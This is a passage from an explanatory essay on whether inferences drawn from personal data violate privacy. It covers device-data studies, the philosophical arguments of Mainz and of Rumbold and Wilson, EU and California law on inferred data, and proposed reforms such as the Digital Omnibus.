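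In a second study, the researchers showed 132 US adults a simulated report that appeared to analyse their own smart speaker, television or camera. Half the reports showed the device sending a lot of data to advertising companies, and half showed it sending much less. Of the 130 people who answered whether the report matched their expectations, 77 said it did, and the share was nearly the same in both groups.

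They explained a match in several ways. Forty-one people already knew about practices such as collecting viewing history. Twenty were relieved that the device shared less than they had feared, and most of them were in the group that saw little advertising traffic. Fifteen saw data sharing as normal or unavoidable, including one who wrote that people are "almost never given a choice". Only 19 people described the report as a breach of their expectations or a reason for distrust. So most participants had expected at least the general practice, and some of them put up with it because they saw no alternative.

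Participants who were most concerned about data collection before the report were also the most concerned afterwards. The amount of advertising traffic made no significant difference to their concern, though this doesn't rule out a shift that affected both groups equally. In both studies, people who thought the benefits of their devices outweighed the risks were more likely to plan to keep using them, as the privacy calculus would predict. In the home study, the people who wanted to block their devices' traffic were those who thought the benefits didn't make up for the risks, whereas in the experiment they were those who had been worried about data collection from the start.

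These results are a better test of resignation than of foresight, because the reports showed where data went, not what anyone inferred from it. Someone who learns that her television contacted an advertising company still doesn't know whether the company thinks she is ill, unemployed or living alone. To test foresight, researchers could show some owners only the traffic and others the traffic with the inferences drawn from it, then compare what each group had changed a few months later. Khatun and colleagues recorded only which traffic people said they were willing to block, and saying so is much easier than living with a television that has lost some of its features.

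## Do ethics and law treat an inference as a breach of privacy?

Philosophers disagree about whether inferring something about a person from information she freely gave can violate her privacy. EU law is closer to the view that it can, but gives people less control over inferences than over the data they provide.

Both can be tested on the example of a shop much like Target. Claire uses a loyalty card and starts buying unscented lotion and mineral supplements. The shop compares her purchases with those of other customers and concludes that she is pregnant, though she has told nobody.

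### The case that an inference wrongs nobody

The shop hasn't opened Claire's post or followed her home. Her colleagues might reach the same conclusion when she stops drinking wine at lunch, and few people would accuse them of violating her rights.

Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, turns this intuition into a rule that he calls the Inference Principle. Someone who obtains information legitimately can infer anything from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. In his example, Smith tells his friend Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis. Tom concludes that Smith's kidneys have failed, which Smith didn't realise he was giving away. Applied to Claire, the argument has four steps:

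1. The shop obtained her purchase record legitimately, because she chose to use the card.
2. It learned legitimately, from other customers, that people who buy these products are often pregnant.
3. Combining legitimately obtained pieces of information doesn't violate anyone's privacy.
4. So the shop doesn't violate Claire's privacy by concluding that she is pregnant.

Mainz supports the third step by comparing it to Robert Nozick's theory of justice, in which a distribution of goods is just if it arose from a just starting point through just steps. He also relies on a 1975 argument by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson that a person can violate someone's privacy by looking or listening, but not simply by knowing something. If neither knowing about the pregnancy nor anything the shop did to find out was a violation, it is hard to see where the violation occurred.

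The first step is less secure when a company draws the inference than when the colleagues at lunch do. In one version of Mainz's example, Tom asks for the facts because he knows what they reveal, and he also knows that Smith doesn't realise this and would object. Mainz accepts that Tom might then have obtained the facts by deception, in which case the principle wouldn't apply. A shop that offers discounts in order to profile customers who don't expect it is in a similar position. Mainz also allows that companies may have obtained much of their data illegitimately.

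### The case that it can

*Privacy Rights and Public Information* (Rumbold and Wilson, 2018) begins with Samaritans Radar, an app that the suicide-prevention charity Samaritans launched in 2014. The app scanned the public tweets of everyone a user followed and alerted the user to signs of distress, without telling the people who had written the tweets. The charity said privacy was not an issue because the tweets were public, but a petition accused it of sharing sensitive information about people's mental health. The charity withdrew the app nine days after the launch.

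Rumbold and Wilson take from the philosopher Andrei Marmor the idea that people have a right to a reasonable measure of control over how they present themselves. Their argument would apply to Claire as follows:

1. Claire has a right to some control over who learns private facts about her.
2. People give up a right only by intending to.
3. Claire intended to share her purchases with the shop, but not her pregnancy.
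4. So the shop infringes her right by working out the pregnancy, provided it has reason to think she would want to keep it private.

For the second step, they point out that a driver who absent-mindedly leaves her keys in the car hasn't given the car away. They also imagine Annabel, an actress who publishes her DNA to promote medical research, unaware that it reveals a rare genetic disorder. A researcher named Brian spots the disorder and tells the newspapers. It seems clear that he has wronged her, even though she published the data herself.

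An awkward consequence of the argument is that if Annabel met Sherlock Holmes at a party, he would infringe her right just by trying to deduce her condition from her stories. Rumbold and Wilson accept this, but limit the right in several ways. Nobody has a duty to avoid a conclusion they can't help drawing, such as realising from a friend's cooking that he didn't spend the summer at a cookery school. An infringement can also be justified, for example if someone tells the family that his sister has lost her job so that they can help her. And Brian could publish Annabel's eye colour, since he would have no reason to think she wanted to hide it.

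They also exclude judgements of character, because they think it is up to other people to decide whether someone is wise or modest. This would rule out some of the inferences that chatbot users found most personal. The woman in Monteiro and colleagues' study who was upset by an inference about her perseverance would probably have no privacy complaint about the judgement itself, though she might have one about the period of caregiving it was based on.

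Mainz rejects the second step of their argument. If consent is a form of communication, people can communicate consent without meaning to, much as they can say something they didn't intend. He also thinks the duty would be absurdly demanding. Suppose Tim knows that owners of a certain pickup truck usually vote Republican. His neighbour Jones hides his politics but owns one of these trucks and loves talking about it. If Tim knows he can't help drawing the conclusion, he would have to put his fingers in his ears whenever Jones mentioned the truck.

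This objection is much stronger against a duty on neighbours than against one on companies. A shop concludes that Claire is pregnant when she buys lotion only because somebody chose to build a model that looks for pregnant customers. Mainz also objects that Rumbold and Wilson's account implies that having a thought can violate someone's rights, but a rule about what a marketing department may calculate doesn't restrict anyone's thoughts.

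Mainz mentions a rival view from another philosopher, Lauritz Munch, who argues that there is no good reason to treat inferring information differently from observing it directly, for instance with an X-ray device. If the shop had secretly scanned Claire at the door and found that she was pregnant, almost everyone would call it a violation. Mainz replies that the scan takes information she never gave, while the inference uses information the shop already held legitimately. The shop does behave differently in the two cases, but Claire loses control of the same fact in both.

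### Whether accuracy, intent or use matters most

Under a third position, called predictive privacy, a company violates a person's privacy if it uses data about many other people to predict something sensitive about her, against her will or without her knowledge, and the prediction leads to decisions that affect someone's well-being. The prediction doesn't have to be right. The table shows how the three positions apply to versions of Claire's case.

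| What the shop does | Mainz | Rumbold and Wilson | Predictive privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infers the pregnancy correctly and does nothing | No violation | Infringes her right | No violation |
| Infers it correctly and sends coupons that her family sees | The inference is no violation, but the use may be wrong | Infringes her right, and also exposes the fact | Violation |
| Infers a pregnancy that doesn't exist and sends the coupons | Doubtful that a false belief can violate privacy | Unclear, since there is no private fact to protect | Violation, if the coupons harm her |

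The accuracy of the inference matters differently under each position. If Claire isn't pregnant, the shop hasn't discovered anything she was hiding, so it is hard to explain her complaint as one about privacy under the first two positions. She could still be badly affected if the coupons led her parents to believe she was pregnant.

For Rumbold and Wilson, the intent that matters is mainly the customer's, which a shop can only guess at. The shop's intent matters more in Mainz's argument, because a company that collects purchase records under false pretences can't rely on his principle.

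The philosophers in this debate all think it matters how inferred information is used. Mainz thinks Facebook may act wrongly if it uses inferred political views to manipulate voters, even though he doesn't think that inferring them violates privacy. So in most cases that reach the news, the philosophers could agree that someone acted wrongly and disagree only about whether to call it a privacy violation.

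They still disagree about the first row, where a database records a customer as "pregnant" and nobody acts on it. Rumbold and Wilson have the stronger case if the shop set out to learn something it knew customers would want to hide. The record could leak or be sold, and the shop could easily have avoided creating it.

### When inferred data counts as personal or sensitive

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identifiable person. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in favour of a trainee accountant who wanted to see his marked exam script, and held that opinions and assessments of a person can be personal data. A conclusion about Claire is an assessment of her, so it should count too. But when Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019) reviewed the law in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, they described the legal status of inferences as heavily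 disputed, partly because the Court had decided in 2014 that the legal analysis in an immigration file wasn't personal data, although the facts in it were.

Companies may not process the special categories of data, which include health and sexual orientation, without explicit consent or another specific exception. In August 2022, the Court ruled on inferences of this kind in case C-184/20. Lithuanian law required the head of an organisation that received public money to declare private interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online. The declarations could name a spouse or partner. A name isn't sensitive in itself, but readers could deduce the declarant's sexual orientation from it. The Court held that publishing data from which people can deduce sexual orientation counts as processing sensitive data.

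In a 2023 case involving Meta, the Court added that it makes no difference whether the sensitive information is correct or whether the company was trying to obtain it. In 2024 it decided that an online order for medicines sold only in pharmacies is health data, even though the customer might be buying them for someone else. Under these rulings, the shop would almost certainly need Claire's explicit consent to predict her pregnancy, even if the prediction was wrong.

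The Court hasn't clearly said how far this reasoning extends. A supermarket's records of halal meat or gluten-free bread could also indirectly reveal religion or illness. Applied strictly, the rulings would make much of an ordinary shopping history sensitive, even if the shop never tried to infer anything from it.

California's main privacy law explicitly includes inferences in its definition of personal information if a business draws them to create a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics, behaviour or abilities. The law also lets people limit how businesses use sensitive information such as health data, but only if the business handles that information to infer characteristics about them. The EU's rules, by contrast, can apply even if nobody intended to infer anything.

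### Seeing, correcting and deleting an inference

Wachter and Mittelstadt call inferences "economy class" personal data because people have weaker rights over them than over other personal data. The table shows the main rights in the EU and California.

| What someone wants to do | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| See the inference | Yes, but the company may be able to withhold trade secrets | Yes, but the company need not reveal trade secrets |
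| Correct it | Yes, if it is inaccurate | Yes, if it is inaccurate |
| Delete it | Only on certain grounds, such as unlawful processing | Generally only data collected from the person |

Californians have a right to see the inferences a business has drawn about them, but no general right to delete them. They can ask for the information a business has collected "about" them, and in a 2022 opinion the state's attorney general concluded that this includes inferences the business drew itself, even from public records. But they can ask a business to delete only information it collected "from" them. Claire could therefore make the shop delete her purchases but might still be unable to make it delete the conclusion. A separate law is stricter for data brokers, which since August 2026 have had to delete nearly all the information they hold about anyone who asks through a state website.

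Correcting an inference is difficult because predictions are rarely true or false. If the shop's file lists Claire as 72% likely to be pregnant and she isn't, the shop could argue that the figure accurately records its model's calculation. The Court of Justice took a similar view of exams in the 2017 case. Candidates can't use the right of correction to change wrong answers, although they could use it if someone had mixed up the scripts. Wachter and Mittelstadt conclude that data protection law gives people control over how companies collect their data, but very little over how companies evaluate it.

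In the EU, Claire does have one strong right: if she objects to the shop profiling her for direct marketing, it has to stop. Someone who objects to a lender's risk score has no such guarantee, because the lender can try to show that it has compelling reasons to continue. EU law therefore gives people more control over adverts than over some decisions that could affect them much more.

### A right to reasonable inferences

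Wachter and Mittelstadt propose a new right to close this gap. It would apply to "high-risk" inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage someone's reputation, or that are hard to verify but affect important decisions. Before drawing such inferences, a company would have to explain:

- why the data is an acceptable basis for the inference
- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose
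- whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable

People could then challenge an inference they considered unreasonable. Claire's shop would have to justify using someone's groceries to detect a pregnancy, explain why it needs to know about the pregnancy to send coupons, and show how often it is wrong. Even with a highly accurate model, the shop could fail to justify the method or the need, so the proposal covers complaints that an inference is none of the company's business as well as complaints that it is false.

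The proposal would be harder to apply to a chatbot. Monteiro and colleagues' tool produced hundreds of inferences per person, and nobody could write a justification for each one. A company could justify whole categories, such as inferences about relationships, but it wouldn't know in advance exactly what the model would infer about a particular user. Wachter and Mittelstadt also expect the proposal to conflict with trade secrets, intellectual property and the freedom to run a business.

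The EU hasn't adopted this right, though people can now get an explanation of some decisions after they are made. In 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an explanation of how the system had actually used her data. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, a court or regulator has to weigh that claim against the person's right to the explanation.

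Mainz would oppose the proposal in principle. He argues that if the law is supposed to follow morality, privacy laws probably shouldn't cover inferences from legitimately obtained information.

### The EU's proposed changes

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other laws. A draft leaked earlier that month would have limited the special categories to data that directly reveals something like a person's health or sexual orientation. This would have largely undone the 2022 ruling, since a partner's name reveals sexual orientation only by deduction. The Commission left this change out of the published proposal, so inferred sensitive data would remain sensitive. However, the proposal would add exceptions, including one for developing and operating AI systems.

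The member states announced their negotiating position in October 2026, in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They rejected the Commission's narrower definition of personal data and would let companies use sensitive data to train AI models, with new safeguards, according to *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White, 2026). White does not describe any attempt to revive the leaked limit on inferred data.

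The Vienna-based campaign group noyb objects to another part of the text. In *AI* (2026), the group argues that companies could generally use personal data "in the context of AI" without asking for consent, because the law would assume that they had a legitimate interest in doing so. That could make it easier for a chatbot company to infer its users' jobs or habits. Inferences about health or religion would still need a separate exception. The text also refers to people's existing right to object, according to noyb, but the group considers this no real safeguard.

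The proposals could also make inferences harder to find. The Commission's version would let companies refuse a request to see data if they consider that the person is abusing the right for purposes other than data protection. *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (Turki, 2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study that concluded the proposal weakens employees' data rights. The article gives the example of Uber drivers who used such requests to defend their rights as workers. A driver who asks what an app has concluded about his reliability may well be thinking about his pay rather than data protection.

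None of this is law yet. When White reported on the Council's agreement in October, the European Parliament still had to agree on its own position before negotiations on the final text could start. Members of the Parliament had proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the privacy parts of the package, according to noyb's *Ranking* (2026), so the treatment of sensitive data could still change.

### Regulating harmful uses instead

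Some people think lawmakers shouldn't focus on inference at all. For example, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, argues in *How Personalization Drives Consumer Choice and Autonomy* (2026) that regulators should target "demonstrable harms rather than technical capabilities".

ITIF argues partly from history. In the 1990s people personalised services themselves, for example by choosing the news and weather panels on their My Yahoo page. As the number of products, films and websites grew, this became impractical, and services began to infer what people wanted from their behaviour. By 2016 Netflix reported that recommendations led to more than 80% of what people watched on it. A rule against inference would therefore restrict something that many people use every day and seem to like. ITIF would instead treat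 low-risk conveniences differently from practices that involve manipulation. It cites Uber as a company that has set limits for itself, by promising not to base individual prices on things like a customer's phone model or battery level.

This approach fits the philosophers' agreement that use matters. It would spare regulators from deciding whether each harmless guess about someone's taste in music needs a legal basis. But harm is hard to show when people don't know what a company has inferred. If an insurer charged Claire more because it had bought the shop's prediction, she would see only the price. And in the coupon case, regulators could act only after her family had found out.

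ITIF partly answers this by also recommending that people be able to see significant data practices, change their preferences, and manage or delete what a system remembers. These measures would apply before anyone had proved harm, which puts ITIF closer to Wachter and Mittelstadt than its emphasis on demonstrable harm suggests. However, ITIF wouldn't require a company to justify an inference in advance.

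### What the law protects and what people want

The ChatGPT users in Monteiro and colleagues' study mainly wanted to correct wrong inferences and to limit who could use accurate ones. The law helps more with limiting use. In the EU, a company needs a legal basis to pass an inference to an advertiser, and Californians can tell businesses not to sell or share their information. The right to correction helps less because it works best for errors of fact. The user whose single request the system recorded as a habit would have a fairly good claim, but someone who disagreed with a description of their personality would have more trouble showing that it was inaccurate.

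The law's list of sensitive subjects also differs from people's own. The EU's special categories include health but not money, relationships or stress at work. If Nadia's chatbot infers that she is separating from her partner, that is probably ordinary personal data, while a guess that she is coeliac counts as sensitive even if she tells people freely. Schoenebeck and colleagues concluded that no revised list would fit everyone. But lawmakers need some categories that companies can apply in advance, and a rule based on what each person minds would be very hard to follow.

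People were also most uncomfortable with inferences they hadn't expected. The GDPR requires companies to tell people what they do with their data, but companies usually do this in privacy notices, which people read, if at all, long before the system infers anything. Few people look up what has been inferred about them, as Büchi and colleagues found among Facebook users. Claire could use her right to see what the shop concluded about her, but only if she suspected it had concluded something.
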